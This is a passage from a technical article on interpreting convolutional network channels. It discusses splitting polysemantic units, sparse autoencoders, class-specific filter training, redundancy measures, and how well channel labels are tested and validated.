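| DUNE, first subunit | (2, ½, 0) | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| DUNE, second subunit | (0, ½, 2) | 1.5 | 5.5 |

DUNE's subunits add up to the original sum on any input, because their weights add up to the original weights and their biases to the original bias:

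Σ (w⁽ᶜ⁾ · q + b⁽ᶜ⁾) = w · q + b

The network adds the subunits' outputs before it applies the next non-linear function, so everything downstream stays the same up to rounding. Dividing the weights among subunits at random would be just as exact, so showing that the subunits mean anything requires separate evidence.

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with random splitting on DINOv2, a vision transformer. They took the 100 images that activate each unit most and averaged the similarity of the network's own representations of them. The average was 36% for the original units, 36% after random splitting and 65% for DUNE's subunits. They also tested how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation on new images, by correlating predicted and actual values. The figures, in the same order, were 10%, 13% and 34%. The gain therefore comes from the contribution patterns and not just from having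 more units.

They also had three vision-language models judge which of two sets of top images was more coherent. DUNE's subunits won 67% of these comparisons and the original units 43%. A factorisation method related to the one in CRAFT won 78%, although it reproduces the activations only approximately.

Separate subunits allow finer interventions. In a vision-language model that writes captions, Bağcı and colleagues set the units that supported a given object to zero and checked whether the object disappeared from the caption. Disabling original units removed the object from 19% of captions and kept 78% of the other objects. Disabling subunits removed it from 36% and kept 75% of the others, which is a clear improvement, though most captions still mentioned the object.

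The number of things a channel appears to respond to depends on the clustering settings, so a statement such as "this channel has five meanings" is incomplete without them. On DINOv2, the method found an average of four groups per unit when it used the 60,000 strongest activations and eight when it used 400,000. Allowing smaller clusters raised the average to eleven. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted these settings to match the number of features in competing methods.

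Splitting units that respond to unrelated things can also create redundancy. The method treats each unit separately, so subunits of different units may respond to the same concept. In the layer with six features in four channels, every channel would split into three subunits, giving twelve subunits in total, two for each feature. Bağcı and colleagues suggest using correlation to remove such duplicates afterwards. But unless the duplicates match perfectly, removing them loses the exactness that was the method's main advantage.

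### Features that no single channel shows

A feature may be so thinly spread that no channel responds to it clearly. Splitting channels one by one won't find it. A sparse autoencoder works on the whole layer instead. It is a small auxiliary model that rewrites the layer's activations x as a sum of directions from a large learned set:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is a direction in the space of channels and fᵢ(x) is its nonnegative amount. In the basic version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the amounts. The second term keeps most amounts at zero, so each position is reconstructed from a few directions.

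For the six-feature layer, the ideal directions are the rows of the table, so a picture of a cat can be described using only the first row. Even a perfect autoencoder can't recover information the layer has lost. For example, the activation (1, 1, 1, 1) could come from a cat and a boat, a car and a tree, or a clock and a dog.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many directions as channels. Most positions in an image produce weak activations, so Gorton sampled strong activations more often. In the two deepest of these layers, the autoencoder covered only one branch, a group of filters with the same window size.

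Curve detectors were a natural test because they are one of the best-studied families of rotated filters. Gorton showed the network artificial curves at many orientations and radii. Some of the learned features closely matched known curve channels. Others responded most to orientations between the known channels' peaks.

The autoencoder receives only channel activations, so some channels must respond to the curves in these gaps, and the new features are combinations of those channels. The network itself may not treat such a combination as a separate feature. Suppose a curve lies halfway between two detectors and activates both at 1. Describing it with two features gives a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while using one new direction of length 1 gives a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty can therefore favour an extra curve feature even if the network has just two broadly tuned detectors.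 Settling this would require checking whether later layers respond to the combination in a way that its two parts don't explain. Either way, a list of single channels gives the wrong impression that the network doesn't respond to curves at these orientations.

Gorton also looked at channels that earlier researchers had found hard to interpret. One responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into three features: one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error of the autoencoder and trained two more with a stronger penalty. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. That supports the suspicion, but it also means that the result depends on λ, and nothing in the experiment fixes the right value. (The index of this channel is 359 in the paper's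 text and 349 in a caption, so anyone who wants to repeat the analysis should check both.)

Another channel responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and a detector for furry boundaries in the same orientation. Gorton examined images at ten levels of activation for these features, which guards against overlooking unrelated things that a feature responds to only weakly. Gorton considers the examples representative but doesn't test them systematically.

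### What sparse autoencoders lose

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the method to another CNN by training a sparse autoencoder on the last stage of a ConvNeXt that identifies aircraft models. Several features corresponded to recognisable parts of an aircraft. Sharma also suppressed selected features and blurred the matching image patches to measure the effect on class scores and confidence. Some features remained polysemantic, and their locations in the image were only approximate. The autoencoder reduces the mixing but does not guarantee that each feature has one meaning.

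The features an autoencoder finds also depend on which activations it is trained on. *SALVE* (2025) trains one on the 512 values that ResNet-18 produces after global average pooling, and uses the learned features to edit the network. Pooling removes all information about position, so if two patterns often appear in the same photographs but in different places, they are harder to separate than they would be in activations from single positions. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of superposition across layers. An autoencoder trained on one layer would capture only part of a feature that is spread across several.

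The comparison by Bağcı and colleagues includes one CNN, ConvNeXt V2 Base. The table shows results for DUNE and four sparse autoencoder variants on a layer in the network's last stage. The first column ranks the methods by the vision-language models' judgements, with 1 the best. The next two columns give the measures described above, and "variance kept" is the share of the layer's variance that the method reproduces.

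| Method | Coherence rank | Similarity of top images | Prediction from one concept | Variance kept | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 6 | 9.9% | 18.2% | 100% | 86.74% |
| DUNE | 4 | 32.7% | 18.5% | 100% | 86.74% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 1 | 25.7% | 29.8% | 84.8% | 86.70% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 2 | 30.4% | 33.0% | 84.0% | 86.69% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 3 | 23.4% | 27.5% | 84.4% | 86.67% |
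| Archetypal autoencoder | 5 | 17.4% | 19.1% | 73.9% | 86.66% |

These results are much less favourable to DUNE than those on DINOv2. Its subunits have more uniform top images than the original channels, but a single concept predicts their activation hardly any better (18.5% against 18.2%). DUNE forms its clusters from strong activations, so the top images improve, as expected. A reader who labelled a subunit from its top images would still often be wrong about when it responds. The layer also has about seven and a half times as many units to label.

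Three of the four autoencoders did clearly better on prediction and lost at most 0.07 percentage points of accuracy. The loss of variance is larger, at about 15%. Accuracy may not reflect this loss, because a classifier often gives the same answer after a small change in its activations. Anyone using the features to explain a particular score or a rare mistake needs to check that the missing variance doesn't matter in that case, which can't be determined from averages over ImageNet.

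Accuracy fell further on DINOv2. Replacing the activations with reconstructions reduced it from 84.3% to between 77.6% and 82.9% for six of seven autoencoders. The seventh kept almost all of the accuracy, but the judges found its features coherent less often than the original units. There is evidently a trade-off between better reconstruction and clearer features.

Different training runs can also produce different features. Bağcı and colleagues trained each autoencoder on DINOv2 three times with the same data and different random starts, then matched the most similar directions between each pair of runs. The average cosine similarity of the matched directions ranged from 13% to 87%, depending on the variant. DUNE, which has no random start, scored 92%, and the remaining variation came from numerical differences in the clustering. They ran this test only on the transformer. For a CNN, it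 is sensible to repeat the training and trust a feature more if it reappears.

### Training filters to have one role

Another approach is to prevent mixed filters from forming. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2018), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, added an extra loss for each filter in a high layer. The loss is lower when the filter's feature map has a single peak on images of one category and stays inactive on all others. Each filter then tends to respond to one object part, such as an animal's head, without training on part labels.

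Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, assign filters to classes by learning a table of gates between 0 and 1, with one gate for each pair of class and filter. Training alternates between ordinary passes and passes that multiply each filter's feature map by its gate for the labelled class. A penalty keeps most gates closed, so each filter is used for only one class or a few.

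A class-specific filter is active for only one class, but it can respond to several different things in that class's images, such as a cauliflower's florets, its leaves and the kitchen counter beneath it. Conversely, a wheel detector responds to only one kind of thing but is active for cars, buses and bicycles. If each filter were strictly assigned to one class, the network would have to learn redundant wheel detectors for these classes instead of sharing one.

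More recently, *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) describes a CNN that learns sparse features during training. The paper argues against fitting an autoencoder afterwards because two layers may be too few to turn dense activations into sparse ones accurately. The CNN makes its predictions from the sparse features themselves, so there is no reconstruction error.

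A successful class-specific network shows that class-specific filters can solve the task, but an ordinary network may solve it differently. The extra loss is needed because ordinary training doesn't reliably produce such filters. In the six-feature layer, a limit of one feature per channel would leave room for only four features. The network would need two more channels or would have to drop two features, and either change would make it a different network.

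That may not matter to someone free to choose the model, since the explanation only has to fit the network in use. But someone studying an existing ResNet-50 has to work on that network's own channels. An obvious test for channel 1660 would be to disable only the cauliflower part and see whether the network still recognises digital clocks. Hesse and colleagues measured how the two parts respond, but not how disabling one affects the predictions.

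## What a label on a single filter establishes

A perfect split of channel 1660 would give each part a clear label, such as "digital clock", but the label would not show how that part affects the network's predictions. A general argument against per-filter explanations starts from this gap:

1. A label describes which inputs activate a filter.
2. Explaining the network's behaviour requires the filter's effect on the output.
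3. That effect depends on the other filters.
4. A label alone therefore doesn't explain the network's behaviour.

### Testing the premises

Most labels satisfy the first premise because they are what Oikarinen and colleagues call input-based explanations. Whether a particular label correctly describes the activations is an empirical question.

Some descriptions also take the output into account. Achtibat and colleagues choose a filter's example images by relevance (its contribution to a prediction) instead of activation. In a VGG-16, they examined several filters that respond to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The images with the highest activation suggested that these filters detect white strokes, while those with the highest relevance suggested that the network uses them to detect written characters. One of them, filter 361, helps the network recognise safes, whistles and can openers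 by the watermarks on their photographs, but it also helps with a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. "Thin white lines" would describe what activates the filter in all these cases, but a description of its use has to name the class and could become false if the later layers changed.

Whether we need to know a filter's effect depends on what we want to explain. To explain why the network answered "safe", we need to know what the filter contributed to that answer. To find out whether a layer distinguishes a brighter left pixel from a brighter right one, we only need to know what activates its filters. The units of a classifier's last layer are a special case because their activations are the class scores, so a correct description of what activates the "safe" unit already describes the network's behaviour.

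A filter's effect does not always depend on the other filters. In classifiers with global average pooling, the contribution of each channel in the last convolutional layer to the class score is independent of the other channels. In earlier layers, the other channels usually matter. Suppose one later unit computes ReLU(A) and another computes ReLU(A − D). On the patch (3, 1), A outputs 2 and D outputs 4. Removing A lowers ReLU(A) from 2 to 0, but ReLU(A − D) is 0 with or without A. The effects differ even though A has the same label and both units give it the same weight.

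Even where the other channels don't matter, you can't tell from a channel's label whether it counts for or against a class, because the label is the same whether the channel's class weight is positive or negative. In earlier layers, knowing the label and the weights that later layers apply to the filter's output still isn't enough to determine the filter's effect, because that effect also depends on other filters.

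This conclusion only concerns labels used alone, so a defender of labels can accept it. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah compares naming a channel to giving a program variable an informative name. The name makes the rest of the code easier to read, though it doesn't explain what the program does.

Labels combined with a measure of effect can also lead to testable predictions that neither would suggest alone. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) looked for the channels that contribute most to the class "ox" in ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier. Some of these channels had labels such as "palm tree", "cart" and "Indian person", because many ox photographs in the dataset show farmers at work. If the labels and contributions are right, a picture with these things but no ox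 should still receive a high ox score. Dreyer and colleagues generated such pictures, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of those that combined all three.

### The best-supported labels

The strongest case for explaining single channels comes from InceptionV1. Ten channels in its layer mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments that they really are curve detectors:

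| Evidence | Finding | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | They consistently show curves | Activation |
| Dataset images | The strongest activations come from curves in the expected orientation, moderate ones from less perfect curves | Activation |
| Drawn curves | Each channel responds near its own orientation, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners | Activation |
| Rotated images | As one channel's response fades, that of the next channel rises | Activation across the family |
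| Incoming weights | Positive weights from earlier curve detectors follow the shape of the curve | How the activation arises |
| Later use | The next layer uses the channels to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature | Effect on later units |
| Handwritten weights | A network with weights set by hand responds to curves in a similar way | How the activation arises |

Optimised images and top dataset images show only what activates a channel strongly. To cover weaker responses, one researcher sorted more than 800 images for channel 379 by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves in a very different orientation, and unrelated images. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves, but the channel is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Across the whole dataset, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total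 activation. Some of the rest came from faint curves that the researcher had missed. The label "curve" is therefore very reliable for strong activations and less reliable for weak ones.

Drawing curves let researchers vary orientation and radius separately. Some simple drawings raised a channel's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Barely visible changes to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations, so the label predicts the general pattern of the responses but not their exact size.

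The handwritten network is a harder test, because knowing the label alone is not enough to build a curve detector. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared its responses to drawn curves with those of InceptionV1 and found them similar across a range of radii and orientations. According to the Alignment Newsletter, one of the researchers set roughly 50,000 parameters without looking at the original weights. The handwritten network detected curves but was less robust to colours and textures than the original. The match therefore supports the account of how InceptionV1 detects a curve's shape, but that account omits part of what makes the original channels work on photographs.

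These results show that a label can survive several different tests, but that much of the evidence for it comes from outside the single channel. The handwritten network reproduces the earlier layers as well as the curve detectors. The ten detectors work in almost the same way apart from their orientation, so a researcher who understands one can explain the others. Shah estimates that this kind of symmetry reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

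Only the argument from later use concerns the channels' effects. It describes the main connections but doesn't measure how they affect a class score. It makes the label useful for understanding the next layer, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy the network would lose without one curve detector. Neighbouring detectors respond to overlapping ranges of orientation, so the loss could be small even though the label is correct.

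*Zoom In* acknowledges that a curve detector could also respond to something else in rare cases, and that many of the smaller incoming weights remain unexplained. The additional curve features that Gorton found suggest that the ten original labels together don't fully describe how the layer represents curves, but they don't make those labels wrong.

Curves were also a favourable choice because they are easy to draw and curve detectors are similar to the edge detectors that most researchers already accept. Even so, studying these ten channels took months. Most published labels rest on much less evidence, often just the images that activate the filter most, so the success of the curve study doesn't show that those labels are correct.

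### Many filters with one label

Labelling a whole layer often gives many filters the same label. SemanticLens, the method from Dreyer and colleagues, measures this overlap without assigning labels first. For each channel, it takes the images that activate the channel most (30 in the ImageNet experiments) and crops each to the part that caused the activation. A vision-language model, trained to match pictures with text, turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the channel. Two channels are semantically similar if their average vectors have a high cosine similarity.

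Writing θₖ for the vector of channel k, the redundancy score of a layer with m channels is

redundancy = (1/m) · Σ max over j ≠ k of cos(θₖ, θⱼ)

where the sum runs over all channels k. The score is thus the average similarity between each channel and its nearest neighbour. Suppose two dog channels have a similarity of 0.9, and a car channel has a similarity of 0.3 to the nearer of them. The score is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.7, which doesn't mean that 70% of the channels are redundant.

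The score counts only each channel's nearest neighbour, so a layer with 50 pairs of similar channels can get the same score as a layer with one group of 100. The score also tends to rise with the number of channels, since each channel then has more possible neighbours. Dreyer and colleagues found higher redundancy in larger and wider networks such as ResNet-101, and more polysemantic channels in narrow networks such as ResNet-18. They suggest that wider layers leave more room for redundancy, which may make the network more robust, but some of the difference in redundancy could come from having more channels to compare.

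Training also affected the score. Dropout made the channels of a VGG-13 more redundant but also clearer, meaning that each channel's example images resembled one another more. It had little effect on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Penalising large activations during training made channels clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant. RoyChowdhury and colleagues had found slightly fewer duplicate filters with dropout, but they compared weights in fully connected networks, so the two results don't contradict each other.

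In user studies, SemanticLens's measures of similarity, clarity and polysemanticity correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. This is good evidence that SemanticLens identifies channels whose example images look alike to people, but not that the network uses those channels in the same way.

Channels that share the label "dog" can detect different features, so the shared label does not show that they are redundant. The last convolutional stage of ResNet50v2 has more than a hundred channels related to dogs, but about 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and copies of one general dog detector would not help the network tell them apart. Dreyer and colleagues report that ResNet50v2 learned specific fur textures. An ordinary ResNet-50 uses one channel for a mop-like texture to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, while ResNet50v2 has a separate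 channel for the Komondor.

Dreyer and colleagues warn that semantically redundant channels need not be functionally redundant. They give the example of zebra stripes and the stripes of a striped boarfish. If a network had a channel for each pattern, both could be labeled "stripes", but the network would need both channels to distinguish the animals.

Achtibat and colleagues found a real case in a VGG-16, where four filters respond to similar parts of an image and all seem to detect buttons or keys. They traced each filter's contribution to the correct class on a picture of a remote control and on a picture of a laptop:

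| Filter | Typical pattern | Contribution to "remote control" | Contribution to "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Round buttons | Positive | Negative |
| 94 | Round buttons | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard keys | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | None | None or weakly negative |

Filter 446 matters for typewriter keyboards instead. Someone who saw the similar activations might label all four filters "button", which would remove a distinction the network uses. The table describes two chosen examples and relies on relevance scores, so it doesn't show how often similar filters have opposite roles. It does show that correlated activations don't establish that filters are interchangeable.

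Even all the channels with a given label may not contain everything the network represents about that feature. Dreyer and colleagues tested a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from other skin conditions. They identified 40 of the 512 channels in its penultimate layer as responding to irrelevant things such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin, and removed all 40 without retraining.

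The network remained highly sensitive to rulers, plasters and red tints. For example, adding a red tint still reduced its accuracy on images without melanoma by over 20%. Retraining on images with these features added artificially worked much better. Some channels may have had the wrong labels, or the information may have been spread over channels that mainly respond to something else. Even a complete list of the channels labelled "ruler" may therefore omit some through which rulers affect the output.

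### Whether the labels are right

All these comparisons assume that the labels describe the channels' activations correctly. The usual check is to show people a channel's top images and ask whether they fit the label. Oikarinen and colleagues use an imaginary unit that responds to pets to show why this isn't enough. In a test set of six images, the unit is active on two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

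| Label | Active images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Suppose a filter is active on images of pets, in this case dogs and cats. Looking only at active images measures the percentage that fit the label, which Oikarinen and colleagues call recall, and can't distinguish "pet" from "animal". Looking only at images that fit the label measures precision, the percentage that activate the filter, and can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Intersection over union (IoU) penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow, so "pet" scores highest.

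Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for 18 evaluation measures. They started with a good label for each unit and a record of which images it fits. In one test, they randomly removed half of the images from the record, as if the label were too narrow. In the other, they added random images until the record was twice as long, as if the label were too broad. A useful measure should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often the score fell by more than 0.001, averaged over vision and language models:

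| Measure | Score fell when the label was too narrow | Score fell when the label was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, with half the sample from the strongest activations | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, with an ordinary random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Many measures fail because most features are rare. Suppose a label perfectly matches a unit that is active on 5 of 10,000 images. Adding five wrong images to the record lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.95%, because the label is still right about all the other images, but it lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5. Only five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

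They also applied the measures to units whose function is known, such as the class units in a classifier's last layer, and checked whether the correct labels scored higher than the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67. Precision did almost as well as IoU despite failing one of the earlier tests, so a measure that fails a test can still be informative, though it is risky to rely on it alone.

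Another way to check a label is with generated images. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a proposed label to an image generator and measure how often the resulting pictures strongly activate the channel. For channel 162 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18, the top images suggested two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Generated pictures of curly coats activated the channel 98% of the time, compared with 26% for round beards. The beard label was therefore probably wrong, even though it seemed to fit the top images.

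For ResNet-50, labels from earlier methods activated their channels 45% to 58% of the time on average, while those from Ji and colleagues did so about 86% of the time. Part of this advantage comes from selection, because their method discards labels that fail this test and skips channels without a clear function. The low figures for the earlier methods are more informative, because they suggest that many labels based on existing images don't hold for new ones.

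A high activation rate doesn't show that a label is complete. Pictures of dogs would activate the imaginary pet unit every time, even though the label "dog" leaves out cats. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this is why tests based on generated images generally favour narrow labels. Top images and generated images can each reveal errors that the other misses.

Optimised images are less reliable evidence than they may seem. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) compared how InceptionV1 processes natural and optimised images. For class units in the last layer, whose function is known, it measured whether an optimised "cat" image activates the same earlier channels as photographs of cats. On the paper's similarity scale, photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The optimised images scored close to 0 throughout the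 first two thirds of the network and higher only in the last third.

An optimised image can therefore activate the "cat" unit without activating the channels that photographs of cats normally do. The label "cat" can still be correct, but the optimised image could easily mislead someone trying to learn how the network recognises real cats. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that anyone able to modify a network can make its optimised images show something unrelated while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

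They also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs that activate a unit most and least does not guarantee correct predictions about other inputs. For example, if brightness runs from 0 to 1, filter A reaches its maximum of 1 on the patch (1, 0). A second filter that computes ReLU(2(x₁ − x₂) − 1) does too, and both output 0 on (0, 1). But on (0.8, 0.1), A outputs 0.7, which is closer to its maximum, while the second filter outputs 0.4, which is closer to its minimum.

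The proof rules out a guarantee that optimised images are reliable, but it doesn't show that they usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses and combining them with other evidence. The curve study does this by adding drawn curves and hand-sorted images, which test responses far below the maximum.

A label can also be wrong because the list of candidate labels lacks the right description, even if the measure used to compare them is good. Network Dissection uses IoU, one of the measures that passed both tests, but still matched channel 372 in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer most closely with "cat", when the channel seems to respond to whiskers that point left. Several other channels in the layer look like curve or boundary detectors but weakly match some object.

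### Which failures come from other filters

A channel's activations don't depend on the other filters in its layer or on later layers, so a wrong description of those activations is an error in the label itself. A label that describes the activations correctly can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the network's behaviour because of what it leaves out.

| Mistake | Source | What would reveal it |
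|---|---|---|
| Calling the whisker channel a cat detector | Poor labelling | Pictures of whiskers, and of cats with their whiskers hidden |
| Calling the pet unit a dog detector | Poor labelling | Other images that activate it |
| Assuming that a correctly labelled channel is indispensable | Other filters can replace it | Removing it alone and together with its substitutes |
| Assuming that an output of 0 means nothing relevant was present | Other filters cancelled the signal | Positive and negative contributions shown separately |
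| Assuming that removing all "ruler" channels removes the influence of rulers | Incomplete labels, other filters, or both | Testing the changed network on images with rulers |

The label "button" is too vague for the four filters that share it. More precise labels, such as "round buttons" and "keyboard keys", would make their roles easier to guess. But even a precise label wouldn't show that filter 357 counts against "remote control", because a filter with the same label could have no effect on that class.

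Labelling channel 1660 only "digital clock" is a mistake that a fuller label, "digital clocks and cauliflowers", would correct. Even with the fuller label, a high activation on a new image would not show which of the two is present. The network has to use other channels to determine that, and so does anyone trying to explain its answer.
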